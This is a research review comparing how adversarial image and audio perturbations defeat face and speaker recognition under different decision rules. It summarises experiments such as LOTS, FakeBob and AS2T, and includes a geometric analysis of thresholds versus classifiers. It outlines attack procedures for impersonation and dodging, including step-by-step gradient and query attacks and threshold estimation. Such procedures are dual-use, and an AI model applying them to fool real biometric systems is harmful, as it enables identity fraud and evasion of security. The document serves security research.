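1. Compute η for the current image.
2. Divide η by its largest absolute value, so that the most influential pixel moves by one brightness level and the others by less.
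3. Subtract the result from the image, and round a copy to whole brightness levels.
4. Submit the rounded copy to the system. Stop if the system takes it for the target, and give up after 500 steps.

*FACESEC* capped the size of its digital noise, but LOTS has no such limit and keeps altering the photograph until it succeeds, so nearly every attempt works. The size of the change is therefore more informative than the success rate. Rozsa and colleagues measured this change with a similarity score meant to follow human perception. They aligned the original and altered photographs and compared their structure, with a score of 1 indicating a perfect match.

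Twelve celebrities acted as attackers, and each tried to impersonate every person on the list. Six of the attackers were on the list themselves. The table gives the average results for the six who were not.

| Decision rule | What the attack aims at | Targets reached (%) | Similarity to the original photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | The target's class probability | 98.4 | 0.983 |
| Classifier | The target's template | 98.3 | 0.987 |
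| Euclidean threshold | The target's template | 100 | 0.990 |
| Cosine threshold | The target's template | 100 | 0.992 |

Rozsa and colleagues concluded that systems using embeddings are easier to attack than the classifier, because attacks on embeddings reached every target and the changes they needed were less visible.

A very small number of targets accounts for the gap in success. On the classifier, each of the twelve attackers failed against 41 to 45 targets, and these were mostly the same people for every attacker, so the twelve results are not independent confirmations of the gap. Rozsa and colleagues suspect that the classifier has trouble recognising these people, whom biometrics researchers call "goats", at all. If so, the classifier's extra resistance is a by-product of its errors, because it is hard to impersonate someone the system seldom identifies.

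For any one attacker and target, the three attacks aimed at a template start from the same photograph and follow the same gradient, so they should produce the same sequence of images and differ only in where they stop. Both threshold systems accepted some image in that sequence for every target. For about 44 targets, the classifier still returned another name after 500 steps, although the embedding had already come close enough to the template to count as a match.

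The experiment also compares the classifier with only one threshold setting, not with threshold systems in general. As the attack moves the photograph toward the template, the altered photograph usually passes the cosine threshold before the classifier's answer changes. A stricter threshold would be passed later, and with a strict enough one the order could reverse. Rozsa and colleagues expected LOTS to work at lower false match rates too, but they did not test this and left open whether the changes would still be hard to see.

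The differences are small. Every pair of attacks differed at p < 0.00001, but with more than 2,600 targets per attacker, even a trivial difference is statistically significant. The choice of attacker mattered more than the choice of decision rule. When attacks on the classifier targeted templates, the average similarity ranged from 0.969 for Idris Elba to 0.994 for Ewan McGregor, a spread more than four times the gap between the classifier and the cosine system. Rozsa and colleagues think that faces near the average are easily changed to match other people, while distinctive faces need stronger changes.

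They also found that the cosine system was more accurate than the Euclidean one on unaltered photographs but easier to attack. Cosine distance, which developers tend to prefer for its accuracy, ignores the length of an embedding, so the attacker only has to get the direction right. Two systems on one network are too few to establish a rule, but they show that a system can be more accurate on ordinary photographs without being more resistant to attack.

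LOTS provides little evidence about "open-set" recognition in the sense *FACESEC* uses, because VGG Face had trained on all 2,622 targets. Networks usually separate strangers less well than the people they trained on, so LOTS would probably have needed a stricter threshold to get the same false match rate on strangers, and a stricter threshold is harder for an impersonator to reach. By contrast, *DiffMI* (2025) describes an attack that reconstructs faces from stored embeddings and does not assume that the victims were in the training data.

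Rozsa and colleagues also tested only impersonation, by attackers with full knowledge of the network. The widest gaps in *FACESEC* concern dodging.

### Adding an "unknown" option

The threshold systems in LOTS replaced the classifier's decision entirely. In *Adversarial Robustness*, Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2017) instead kept the classifier and gave it a way to reject images. They replaced the softmax layer of GoogLeNet, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 kinds of object, with a layer called OpenMax. For each class, OpenMax stores the average vector of class scores over correctly classified training images. When a new image's scores lie unusually far from these averages, OpenMax shifts probability to an additional answer, "unknown".

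The experiment started from twelve images: eight photographs of things such as a bee and a submarine, two computer-generated patterns, and two images of random noise. Softmax had to assign the noise images to known classes, so the network labelled them "velvet" and "window screen", whereas with OpenMax it labelled them "unknown".

The attack then tried to turn each image into every other class, using a version of LOTS that works on the class scores. It had two kinds of target. One was an artificial vector with a score of 100 for the desired class and −100 for each of the other 999. The other was the desired class's stored average. These are the success rates, averaged over the twelve images:

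| Final layer | Attack aimed at artificial class scores (%) | Attack aimed at stored class averages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax (no rejection) | 99.8 | 98.3 |
| OpenMax (can reject) | 79.9 | 98.3 |

OpenMax stopped a fair number of attacks that used the artificial vector. Their success rate ranged from 64.5% when the starting image was a marmot to 91.0% when it was a wine bottle. OpenMax gave almost no protection against attacks aimed at the stored averages, which succeeded 94.7% to 100% of the time. It did not differ significantly from softmax against these attacks in a test that combined success with visibility (p = 0.741).

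No real photograph produces scores like 100 and −100, which is probably why OpenMax caught some of those attempts. But OpenMax treats the stored average as the most typical point of the class, so an attacker who knows how the rejection works can target it directly. The attacker needs the averages to do this, though Rozsa and colleagues conjecture that averaging several ordinary images of the class would work nearly as well.

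This experiment isolates the effect of the option to reject better than the face experiments do, because the network and the classes stay the same. Adding the option made it harder to pass for a chosen class or made no difference, so the results don't support the idea that rejection makes impersonation easier. But the evidence comes from only twelve starting images, and they show objects instead of faces. The team also didn't try the opposite attack, in which a known object becomes "unknown".

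In *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks*, Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues (2025) tested a network trained on 20 classes of object, using images from those classes and from 180 others. The system used the highest class score as its measure of familiarity. They tested attacks in both directions, raising the score to make an unknown object look known and lowering it to make a known object look unknown. With faces, raising the score would let a stranger pass as some enrolled person, and lowering it would be a form of dodging.

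Enevoldsen and colleagues measured the damage by the probability that a randomly chosen known image scores higher than a randomly chosen unknown one. This probability was 0.83 without an attack, and guessing would give 0.5. They then ran two many-step attacks with the same limit on pixel changes. Lowering the scores of known images reduced the probability to 0.06, and raising the scores of unknown images reduced it to 0.01, so under either attack the unknown image scored higher in almost every pair.

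Raising the score was the more effective attack here because the attacker knew which images were unknown and altered only those. When the researchers applied a one-step attack to every image, lowering the scores did more damage, because raising them increased the scores of known and unknown images together and largely preserved their order. A real attacker often knows whether they are enrolled, so the results for the informed attacker are probably more relevant.

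The experiment covers one image collection and one architecture. It has no closed-set counterpart, because a closed-set system never rejects an image and so has no rejection decision to attack. The experiment shows that an attacker can make the system accept images it should reject and reject images it should accept, but it does not show that the system would be safer without a rejection rule.

### Three decision rules for voices

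Speaker recognition works much like face recognition and uses the same three decision rules. *Who is Real Bob?* (Chen, Chen et al., 2019) tested all three with an attack called FakeBob. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) still lists FakeBob among the notable attacks on speaker verification.

FakeBob is a query attack that uses the system's scores. At each iteration it adds 50 different patterns of random noise to the recording, submits the results, and estimates from the scores which change would help. It then takes a small step in that direction. Chen and colleagues allowed up to 1,000 iterations and limited the change at any point of the sound wave to 0.002, on a scale from −1 to 1.

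One formula covers the three rules. Let sᵢ(x) be the score of enrolled speaker i for recording x, and t the speaker whom the attacker wants to impersonate. For open-set identification, the attack minimises

L(x) = max{ τ, maxᵢ≠ₜ sᵢ(x) } − sₜ(x)

and it succeeds once L reaches zero, when the target's score has caught up with both the threshold and every rival. Without τ, this becomes the objective for closed-set identification. Without the rivals, it becomes the objective for verification.

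An attacker on a threshold system also has to find τ, a step that a closed-set attacker doesn't need. FakeBob starts from a rejected recording, raises its score in small increments until the system accepts it, and takes the score at that point as its estimate. On one system with a threshold of 1.45, it estimated 1.47 after about ten minutes.

Chen and colleagues enrolled five speakers and attacked i-vector and GMM systems, which use statistical methods, and an x-vector system, which uses a neural network. FakeBob succeeded 99% or 100% of the time on every system and task, so the comparison uses the average number of iterations. The last two columns come from an extra test with stricter thresholds, which the team did not run on the x-vector system.

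| System | Closed-set identification | Verification | Open-set identification | Verification, stricter threshold | Open-set identification, stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| i-vector | 124 | 84 | 86 | 120 | 125 |
| GMM | 40 | 39 | 38 | 46 | 54 |
| x-vector | 117 | 92 | 95 | not tested | not tested |

The main results for the i-vector and x-vector systems suggest that thresholds make the attacker's work easier, but the original thresholds were lax and accepted roughly one impostor recording in ten. *FACESEC* and LOTS used thresholds that accepted one in a thousand. For a stricter test, Chen and colleagues set the thresholds where false acceptances and false rejections were equally common, at 2.2% for the i-vector system and 5.8% for GMM. The gap on the i-vector system then disappeared, and on GMM the threshold tasks took longer to attack than closed-set identification.

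Chen and colleagues report these figures in an appendix and comment that the results "do not vary too much". This is true of the success rate, which stayed at 99%, but the change removes the only sign that the threshold tasks were easier.

In open-set identification on the i-vector system, FakeBob needed 4 iterations on average for recordings that started with a score between 1 and 1.5, and 187 for those that started at −0.5 or below. The threshold matters so much because lowering it brings it closer to every impostor's starting score. Even so, FakeBob always succeeded against Talentedsoft, a commercial verification system with a threshold strict enough to falsely accept only 0.15% of recordings, and took no more than 50 iterations on average.

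The attackers also differed between tasks. In the closed-set tests, the attacker was one of the five enrolled speakers, so the target's score had to rise above the attacker's own high score. In the threshold tests, the attacker was one of four outsiders. When attacker and target were of the same sex, attacks on the i-vector system took an average of 92 iterations for closed-set identification but only 31 for verification. When they were of different sexes, the averages were much closer, at 146 and 135. The closed-set tests included slightly more different-sex pairs, but weighting both kinds equally would only lower the closed-set average from 124 to 119.

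Chen and colleagues also tried transfer attacks, with louder noise. Recordings computed on the GMM system passed for the target on nine other systems an average of 70% of the time in closed-set identification, 54% in open-set identification and 53% in verification. Closed-set identification was the easiest task to attack on eight of the nine systems, which is the opposite of what *FACESEC* would suggest. Recordings computed on the i-vector system gave mixed results. The team tuned the attack's strength separately for each task, so these differences may not come from the decision rules alone.

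### The same voices in every task

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022) removed several of these problems in their follow-up, *AS2T*. They attacked a single neural network, ECAPA, with ten enrolled speakers, ten outsiders and the same limit of 0.002 on the change to the recording. For each goal, the attackers' recordings came from the same group of speakers whichever rule they attacked. The thresholds again balanced the two kinds of error, at 1% for verification and 2.2% for open-set identification. This time the attackers had full knowledge of the network.

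Nearly every attack succeeded with five small steps, so the differences appear only when the attack is weak. The table gives success rates after a single step, using the best objective found for each task.

| Attacker's goal | Closed-set identification (%) | Verification (%) | Open-set identification (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider passes for a randomly chosen enrolled speaker | 81.6 | 56.9 | 34.3 |
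| An outsider passes for the enrolled speaker with the lowest score | 57.0 | not tested | 2.2 |
| An enrolled speaker passes for another, chosen at random | 23.3 | not applicable | 9.7 |
| An enrolled speaker avoids recognition | 39.1 | 68.7 | 83.9 |

For impersonation, the closed-set system was the easiest to fool and open-set identification the hardest. For dodging, the order was reversed. Chen and colleagues conclude that open-set identification is "more difficult to attack" than closed-set identification, but they base this on the impersonation results, and their dodging results contradict it.

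For the two identification tasks, this pattern follows from the decision rules, as long as both systems compute the same scores. The open-set system ranks identities the same way but rejects the top match if its score falls below a threshold. With the same input, an impersonator therefore can't do better against the open-set system than against the closed-set one, and a dodger can't do worse.

Verification can be harder or easier to attack than closed-set identification, because the impersonator has to reach a threshold but doesn't have to outrank anyone. In *AS2T*, outranking nine other speakers was easier than reaching the threshold. In LOTS, where the impersonator had 2,621 rivals and a different layer produced the class scores, reaching the threshold was slightly easier. The number of rivals may not explain the difference, because *AS2T* repeated its tests with 100 enrolled speakers and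 came to the same conclusions.

The dodging results show a gap in the same direction as *FACESEC*, which also compared verification with closed-set identification, but they cannot support its explanation in terms of training. ECAPA was trained on different recordings, so even the "closed-set" task used speakers who were new to the network. All three tasks in *AS2T* are therefore open-set if the term means that the network was not trained on the people it is tested on, as it does in *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* (2025). The tasks differed in their decision rule. In LOTS, every target was in the training data, so neither experiment varied whether the network had been trained on the people under attack.

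*AS2T* also tests an outsider who wants to pass for any enrolled speaker, such as an intruder in a house where any family member's voice controls the appliances. This intruder would need no attack against a closed-set system, which always picks an enrolled speaker. The open-set identification system accepted 95% of the outsider's recordings after one attack step, compared with the 83.9% of enrolled speakers' recordings that it wrongly rejected. This is consistent with Enevoldsen and colleagues' finding that an informed attacker can raise a score more easily than lower it.

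## Why might a similarity threshold be easier to defeat than a choice among known people?

In the voice experiments, adding a threshold helped dodgers and hindered impersonators. Verification was sometimes easier and sometimes harder to attack than a choice among enrolled people. Both results make sense if we draw the decision rules as regions in embedding space. Cosine similarity depends only on direction, so we can picture each embedding as a point on a sphere.

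### Cones and planes

A verification system with a cosine similarity threshold τ accepts every probe whose embedding lies within an angle of arccos τ of the template. The accepted directions form a cone around the template. Raising the threshold narrows the cone, from a half-angle of 72.5° at τ = 0.30 to 60° at τ = 0.50.

A closed-set classifier stores one vector per person in its last layer. In *SphereFace*, Liu, Wen and colleagues (2017) showed that if these vectors all have the same length and no score includes a bias term, the classifier assigns a face to the person whose vector makes the smallest angle with the face's embedding. The boundary between two people is then a plane halfway between their vectors. With more people, these planes divide the sphere of embedding directions into one region per person.

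A probe can dodge verification by leaving its own cone in any direction, but to dodge the classifier it has to cross a plane to where someone else's score is higher. An impersonator passes verification by entering the target's cone, and can do this without leaving their own cone if the two overlap. The classifier's regions don't overlap, so an impersonator has to leave their own region to be classified as the target.

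The classifier's regions also leave no gaps, so it gives every stranger an enrolled person's name, which is a serious drawback. If 1,000 strangers each claim to be the same enrolled person, a threshold system with a false match rate of 1 in 1,000 accepts about one of them. A classifier with 100 names assigns an average of ten of those strangers to each name, even without an attack.

### A worked example

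The numbers in this example are an illustration, not measurements. A probe has a cosine of 0.70 with the attacker's own template and 0 with another person's template, and the two templates are at right angles. The classifier chooses between these two people and uses the same templates as its class vectors. To succeed, the attacker has to turn the embedding by at least these angles:

- Beating the classifier: arcsin((0.70 − 0) / √2) = 29.7°
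- Dodging verification: arccos τ − arccos 0.70 = arccos τ − 45.6°
- Impersonation in verification: arccos 0 − arccos τ = 90° − arccos τ

The √2 is the distance between the tips of two vectors of length 1 at right angles. The table's last column gives the turn needed for an image to match the other person and no longer match the attacker.

| Decision rule | Dodge (°) | Impersonate (°) | Do both with one image (°) |
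|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 29.7 | 29.7 | 29.7 |
| Threshold 0.20 | 32.9 | 11.5 | 34.4 |
| Threshold 0.30 | 27.0 | 17.5 | 31.1 |
| Threshold 0.40 | 20.8 | 23.6 | 29.7 |
| Threshold 0.50 | 14.4 | 30.0 | 31.2 |
| Threshold 0.60 | 7.6 | 36.9 | 36.9 |

For similarity thresholds between about 0.255 and 0.495, both dodging and impersonation require a smaller rotation than beating the classifier does. Dodging is harder than beating the classifier below this range, and impersonation is harder above it.

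The turns needed for dodging and impersonation add up to 44.4° at every threshold, so changing the threshold to make one attack harder makes the other easier by the same amount. The classifier requires a turn of 29.7° for each attack, or 59.4° in total, so no threshold in this example can match it against both.

For any probe and any two templates, at least one of dodging and impersonation is no harder against the threshold than against the classifier, provided that both rules use the same templates. The shortest path to the classifier's boundary ends at a point equally far from the two templates. Moving the probe by a given angle can increase its angle to its own template, and reduce its angle to the other, by at most that amount. The path must therefore be at least half the difference between the two starting angles. Against the threshold, the distances needed for dodging and impersonation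 add up to that difference, so at least one of them is no more than half of it.

The last column shows where the advantage comes from. An image that matches the other person but not the attacker must score higher for the other person, so it has also crossed the classifier's boundary. Achieving both results is therefore at least as hard as beating the classifier. The threshold system is weaker because the attacker needs only one of them. At a threshold of 0.30, the shortest dodge ends with a cosine of 0.30 to the attacker and still 0 to the other person, so the classifier would still identify the attacker.

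This argument follows from geometry alone, but Tong and colleagues did not test whether it explains the gap in *FACESEC*. The LOTS experiment comes closest to such a test on faces, and its results are consistent with the explanation, because the altered photographs usually passed the cosine threshold before the classifier's answer changed.

### Changes in no particular direction

The angles above assume an attacker who finds the shortest path. A sticker designed on a different network, or a plain one that only hides part of the face, will often push the embedding in a direction mostly unrelated to anyone's template.

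In an embedding space of 512 dimensions, a common size, a random direction is nearly at right angles to every template. Turning the probe's embedding by an angle φ in a random direction therefore lowers its cosine with the attacker's own template to about 0.70 × cos φ, while its cosine with the other person's template stays near 0, typically within 0.04. The cosine with the attacker's template drops below a threshold of 0.50 after a turn of 44°, and below 0.30 after 65°. Even then, the classifier still gives the right name, because that cosine is about 0.30 and the other person's is near 0. If there were 99 other people to choose from, all with templates at right angles to the attacker's, the highest of their cosines would be only about 0.10.

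A threshold system therefore fails under any large disturbance, whereas the classifier fails only if the disturbance shifts the match towards a particular other person. This could explain why wearable patterns made with another network dodged the open-set systems in *FACESEC* much more often than the closed-set ones, and why such patterns rarely achieved impersonation in either setting. It would also explain why stickers worked about equally well on open-set VGGFace whichever network they were made with. Testing this would require plain stickers and masks, which *FACESEC* did not include.

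### Where real networks fall on this scale

Thresholds in current use are often lower than those at which the classifier does better in the example. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025) puts the usual threshold for open-source face networks at around 0.2, and for a deliberately strict prototype at 0.3 to 0.4. At 0.20, the threshold system in the example is harder to dodge than the classifier but much easier to fool by impersonation.

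Networks spread faces out differently, so a threshold alone doesn't show how easy a system is to defeat. The cosine system in LOTS had a threshold of about 0.85, which corresponds to a cone of 32°. A threshold has to be compared with the scores that the same network gives to two photographs of one person.

The right angle between the templates is another simplification. In *ArcFace*, Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018) averaged each person's embeddings from a network trained on CASIA-WebFace and found that the nearest other person's average was about 66° away, both for people in the training set and for people in LFW. Those neighbours are the closest among thousands of people, and a randomly chosen person would usually be further away. The right angle therefore suits a random impersonation target better than it suits the person the attacker could most easily be mistaken for.

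Moving the other template to 66° from the first changes the result. If the rest of the probe's embedding is unrelated to either person, the classifier's boundary is now only 22.4° away. Both attacks are then easier against the threshold system than against the classifier only if the threshold is between about 0.37 and 0.63. At a threshold of 0.30, dodging still takes 27.0°, so the threshold system would be harder to dodge than the classifier.

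Real class vectors needn't coincide with templates either. Deng and colleagues measured an angle of 14° between a person's class vector and average embedding after training with ArcFace, and 44° after training with a softmax that normalises the vectors and adds no margin. The planes of a real classifier may therefore lie far from the midpoint between two templates. *FACESEC* doesn't report its open-set thresholds, so its published results don't show where its five networks fall on this scale.

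### Angles are not pixels

An attacker changes pixels, and the network determines how far a given change turns the embedding. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, state the connection as a theorem. Suppose that near the image x the network never moves the embedding by more than L times the size of the change to the image:

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ L ‖δ‖

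If the decision stays the same for every shift of the embedding smaller than ε, it also stays the same for every change to the image smaller than ε/L.

In the worked example, the 17.5° needed for impersonation at a threshold of 0.30 corresponds to a straight-line distance of about 0.30, and the classifier's 29.7° to about 0.51. If L is 10 for both systems, the guaranteed safe changes are 0.030 and 0.051. But if the classifier runs on a retrained network with an L of 20, its guaranteed safe change falls to 0.026, less than the threshold system's 0.030 despite the wider angle. These figures are lower limits, and the smallest successful change may be much larger.

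For an ordinary network, L can be so large that the guarantee is worthless. Khan and colleagues tested three kinds of classifier on both ordinary networks and networks trained to keep L small. On handwritten digits, a strong white-box attack reduced the accuracy of the ordinary networks to almost nothing with all three classifiers. The best constrained model kept an accuracy of 52.9%, though this figure is measured rather than guaranteed, because the limit on L was enforced only at sampled points during training. Although all three classifiers choose among known classes and the images did not include faces, the result suggests that the network's sensitivity can matter more than the rule applied to its embeddings. Retraining changed the closed-set networks in *FACESEC*, so it may have changed their sensitivity too.

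Measurements in pixels also bear on whether dodging or impersonation is easier. *RobFR* (2020), a benchmark of attacks on face recognition, describes impersonation as generally harder. In the worked example, impersonation takes the smaller turn at any threshold below about 0.38. *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (2019) reports the average squared pixel change that an attack needed against verification on LFW, after up to 100,000 queries to the target:

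| Network | Dodging (× 10⁻⁵) | Impersonation (× 10⁻⁵) |
|---|---|---|
| SphereFace | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| CosFace | 1.1 | 0.53 |
| ArcFace | 1.6 | 1.2 |

Impersonation needed no more change to the image than dodging did, and on CosFace it needed about half as much. The amount varied widely between images, and the difference between the two attacks on SphereFace is too small to mean much. A white-box attack on CosFace also needed more change for dodging (1.7) than for impersonation (0.80).

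These attackers could search for a small change that worked on the target network itself. An attacker who designs a pattern on another network often gets the direction of the change wrong, which lowers an impersonator's chance of success far more than a dodger's. So impersonation can require a smaller change than dodging and still fail more often.

### More photographs, and training on the people themselves

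More photographs of each person could widen the margin under either decision rule. In *FACESEC*, the closed-set systems had 150 photographs per person, while the open-set systems had one.

Suppose that each embedding combines a part common to all photographs of a person with a part due to pose, light and expression, and that this second part is unrelated from one photograph to the next. If two single photographs have a cosine of 0.70, the cosine between one photograph and the average of n others is about

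0.70 / √(0.70 + 0.30/n)

This gives 0.78 for three photographs and 0.84 for 150. Basing the class vector on 150 photographs moves the classifier's boundary in the worked example from 29.7° to 36.2°. Dodging a single-photograph template at a threshold of 0.30 still takes 27.0°. The difference between the two systems grows from less than 3° to more than 9°, although neither decision rule has changed.

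If the threshold system also used an average of 150 photographs, dodging it would take 39.2°, more than the classifier's 36.2°. The gain would be smaller in practice, because averaging can also raise strangers' scores and force the owner to raise the threshold.

None of the face experiments described so far tested this explanation by attacking single and averaged templates side by side.

Training on the people in the test might widen margins in a different way. ArcFace training adds 0.5 radians, or about 29°, to the angle between each photograph and its own class vector before computing the loss. This pushes the network to place each photograph at least 29° closer to its own class vector than to any other. People outside the training data benefit only if what the network learns carries over to their faces.

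The angles in Deng and colleagues' paper don't fairly test whether photographs cluster more tightly for people in the training set than for new people. Photographs of training people lay farther from the person's average embedding (38°) than photographs of people in LFW did (28°), but the training set, CASIA-WebFace, has about 50 photographs per person and LFW has about two. When a person has only two photographs, each makes up half of the average and so is bound to lie close to it.

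A proper test would train two copies of a network, one with images of the test people and one without. It would then attack both using the same photographs, the same number of gallery images and thresholds set for the same false match rate. *FACESEC*, LOTS and *AS2T* did not make this comparison.

### Matching two people at once

In the worked example, the smallest change that achieves impersonation at a threshold of 0.30 gives the altered photograph a cosine similarity of 0.30 to the target and 0.67 to the attacker, so the system would accept it as either person. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2024) call such photographs "multi-identity samples" in *Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* and found that impersonation attacks often produce them.

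The researchers computed impersonation attacks with seven published methods, changing no pixel by more than 10 brightness levels, and set the thresholds for a false match rate of 1 in 1,000. In the LFW tests, 52% to 99.8% of the altered photographs no longer matched the attacker on the network used to compute the attack, compared with 0% to 18% on other networks.

These percentages include photographs that failed to impersonate anyone. For one method, Zhou and colleagues also give the impersonation rate, which averaged 25.6% on two networks that the attacker had not used. On the same networks, 2.2% and 18.2% of the photographs avoided matching the attacker, an average of about 10%. At least 15% of the photographs must therefore have matched both the attacker and the target.

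Zhou and colleagues explain that the attack stops near the boundary of the target's region on the surrogate. The unseen network's boundaries are in different places, so on that network the photograph may enter the target's region without leaving the attacker's.

When Zhou and colleagues added a dodging objective to the same attack, the escape rates rose to 3.9% and 26.5%, with almost no change in impersonation. They then removed the smallest pixel changes and used the freed pixels mainly for dodging, which raised the escape rates to 5.4% and 32.5%, with impersonation at 26.3%. The two objectives conflict, as the worked example would suggest. At a threshold of 0.30, impersonation alone takes 17.5°, while impersonation and dodging together take 31.1°.

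A closed-set classifier returns a single name, so an impersonation succeeds only if the classifier names the target instead of the attacker. A verification system can match a photograph to both people, and its impersonation success rate includes these double matches. *FACESEC* compares impersonation across the two settings, but the closed-set attacker has to achieve more to count as successful.

### What the crop and the threshold do to a success rate

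Even the success rate of one attack on one network can change greatly with how researchers measure it. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026) examines privacy tools that use dodging attacks, altering people's own photographs so that face recognition systems can't match them. Published success rates for these tools often exceed 90%.

Working systems align and crop the face. Parlayıcı and colleagues surveyed thirteen published methods, and only one, from 2021, included this step before measuring success. Most others shrank the whole photograph to the network's input size or cut out a simple box around the face. Parlayıcı and colleagues ran the same altered files through both routes, setting a separate threshold for each at a false match rate of 1 in 100. The table gives average dodging rates on four networks, each attacked with patterns computed on other networks.

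| Attack | Whole photograph (%) | Aligned crop (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard gradient attack with momentum | 54.8 | 24.4 |
| The same attack, computed with the alignment step included | 68.2 | 74.6 |
| Attack that concentrates its changes where they help most | 92.9 | 86.0 |
| TIP-IM, the 2021 method, computed on aligned crops | 17.8 | 42.9 |

TIP-IM had a tighter limit on pixel changes, so its rates aren't directly comparable with the others. Each attack's own rates can still be compared with each other, and those in the first and last rows change in opposite directions. An attack tends to do well when the system processes the photograph as the attacker expected.

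Resampling the face weakened the attack more than removing the background did. When Parlayıcı and colleagues introduced the steps one at a time, the standard attack lost 4.7 percentage points from cropping and 26.6 from resampling the face at its new size and position. On one network, it lost 55.5 points when the sampling positions moved by half a pixel of the network's input.

Borrowed thresholds caused a separate error. Ten of the thirteen methods used the same four values, between 0.167 and 0.409, which researchers had reused since 2021. On aligned crops, these thresholds came close to the intended false match rate of 1 in 100. On whole photographs, they wrongly matched 2.3 to 5.4 in 100 pairs of different people, because the photographs share framing and background, which raises their similarity scores.

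A threshold that is too low makes the cone too wide, so dodging looks harder than it should and impersonation looks easier. Parlayıcı and colleagues confirmed the effect on impersonation by running two published attack methods themselves. With the same altered photographs and networks, correcting the thresholds cut the success rates from 30.2% to 14.1% and from 31.6% to 14.7%.

The same problem could affect *FACESEC*, which does not report the comparisons used to set its thresholds. If the thresholds were too low for its LFW photographs, the study understates how easily attackers could dodge the open-set systems and overstates how easily they could impersonate someone else.

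Success rates also hide differences when nearly all attacks succeed or nearly all fail. Parlayıcı and colleagues varied the strength of the standard attack from 8 to 32 brightness levels. The loss from switching to aligned crops was 2.7 points for the weakest attack, rose to 22.2 in the middle of the range and fell to 5.2 for the strongest. The average shift in cosine similarity, which involves no threshold, stayed between 0.028 and 0.037. The near-perfect success of full-knowledge attacks in *FACESEC* therefore doesn't show that the open-set and closed-set systems had equal margins, and smaller changes might have revealed a difference.

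The difficulty of dodging also depends on which photograph is in the gallery. Privacy studies usually compare the altered photograph with the unaltered original, so the attacker starts with a cosine of 1. At a threshold of 0.30, dodging then requires a turn of 72.5°, compared with 27.0° in the worked example, where the gallery holds a different photograph. Parlayıcı and colleagues repeated their test against other photographs of 142 people. The standard attack still lost 27.5 points when they switched to aligned crops, compared with 37.5 against the originals.

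### Stricter false match rates

An owner who worries about impersonation can demand a lower false match rate. *Adversarial Attacks and Identity Leakage in De-Identification Systems* (Rosberg, Englund and colleagues, 2026) lists the thresholds this requires on several networks, given as cosine distances. The table below converts the ArcFace thresholds to similarities, and its last two columns apply them to the worked example.

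| False match rate | Similarity threshold | Dodge (°) | Impersonate (°) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.24 | 30.5 | 13.9 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.31 | 26.4 | 18.1 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.38 | 22.1 | 22.3 |

In this example, tightening the threshold to make chance matches a hundred times rarer means an impersonator must shift the embedding only about 8° further, and it makes dodging easier by the same amount.

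Rosberg and colleagues also report attack success at these three rates, but they attacked software that protects a person's identity by replacing the face in an image with a synthetic one. They altered the image before the software processed it, then checked whether the synthetic face matched the original person. This differs from both dodging and impersonation of a verification system. An attacker with full knowledge of the software's face network caused a match 20% of the time at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, 15% at 1 in 10,000 and 7% at 1 in 100,000. Without an attack, the synthetic face matched the original person at most 0.2% of the time on average.

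The drop from 20% to 7% shows that a stricter threshold recognises fewer of these synthetic faces. It doesn't measure how well the threshold would stop an impersonator, because the attack was designed to disrupt the replacement software, not to produce a match with a chosen person.

Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026) tested impersonation at strict settings in *Breaking High Confidence*. On the LFW face dataset, their attacks succeeded 92.8% of the time against Amazon's Rekognition service at a confidence threshold of 99, the level recommended for law enforcement. Against open-source networks set to a false match rate of one in a million, the attacks succeeded 33% to 89% of the time.

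## Why do attacks carry over from one face recognition model to another?

An attacker who has a copy of the target network can fool almost any face recognition system, open-set or closed-set. The benchmark *RobFR* attacked 15 face networks with full knowledge of each and searched for the smallest change that worked. With a standard many-step attack, the median photograph needed a change of 1.1 to 1.8 brightness levels per pixel for dodging, depending on the network, and 0.8 to 1.4 for impersonation. In *FACESEC*, Tong and colleagues allowed 8 levels. Full-knowledge attacks on single photographs nearly always succeed with changes that large, so the results can't show whether open-set or closed-set recognition is weaker.

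Open-set and closed-set systems can differ under a transfer attack, where the attacker has only a surrogate model. *FACESEC* found its large gap in wearable dodging with such attacks, so the gap may reflect how similar the networks were as much as their decision rules.

### Aiming at a name or at an embedding

A transfer attack needs something to aim at on the surrogate. A classifier computes the class score of person k from the embedding and that person's class vector wₖ:

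zₖ(x) = wₖ · f(x) + bₖ

Someone on the list can dodge by lowering their own score, which pushes the embedding away from their own class vector. A person who was not in the training data has no class vector. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2018), in *Open Set Adversarial Examples*, describe what happens if the attacker uses a class-score attack anyway:

1. The network scores the photograph against everyone in its training data, and the attack takes the highest-scoring person as a stand-in.
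2. The attack lowers the stand-in's score, which moves the embedding away from the stand-in's class vector.
3. The open-set system ignores the class scores and compares the moved embedding with its gallery.

This helps the attacker only to the extent that the stand-in's vector points the same way as the attacker's own template. Zheng and colleagues' attack instead pushes the embedding itself towards −f(x), the point directly opposite its starting position. If a gallery photograph had a cosine of 0.70 with the original image, it would have a cosine of −0.70 with an altered image whose embedding reached that point.

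They compared this attack with three class-score attacks, with full knowledge of the network. One test used pedestrian photographs from Market-1501, with 751 people for training and 750 others for testing. Another used 100 bird species for training and 100 others for testing. In both, the system ranked a database by similarity to the probe, with no threshold. The third test was closed-set and used CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of ten kinds of object. The table shows how often the top answer was still right, so lower figures mean a more damaging attack.

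| Test | No attack (%) | Best class-score attack, 8 levels (%) | Embedding attack, 8 levels (%) | Best class-score attack, 16 levels (%) | Embedding attack, 16 levels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians, new people | 88.6 | 28.1 | 11.0 | 4.9 | 0.7 |
| Birds, new species | 44.5 | 13.5 | 8.0 | 8.7 | 1.8 |
| Objects, known classes | 93.1 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

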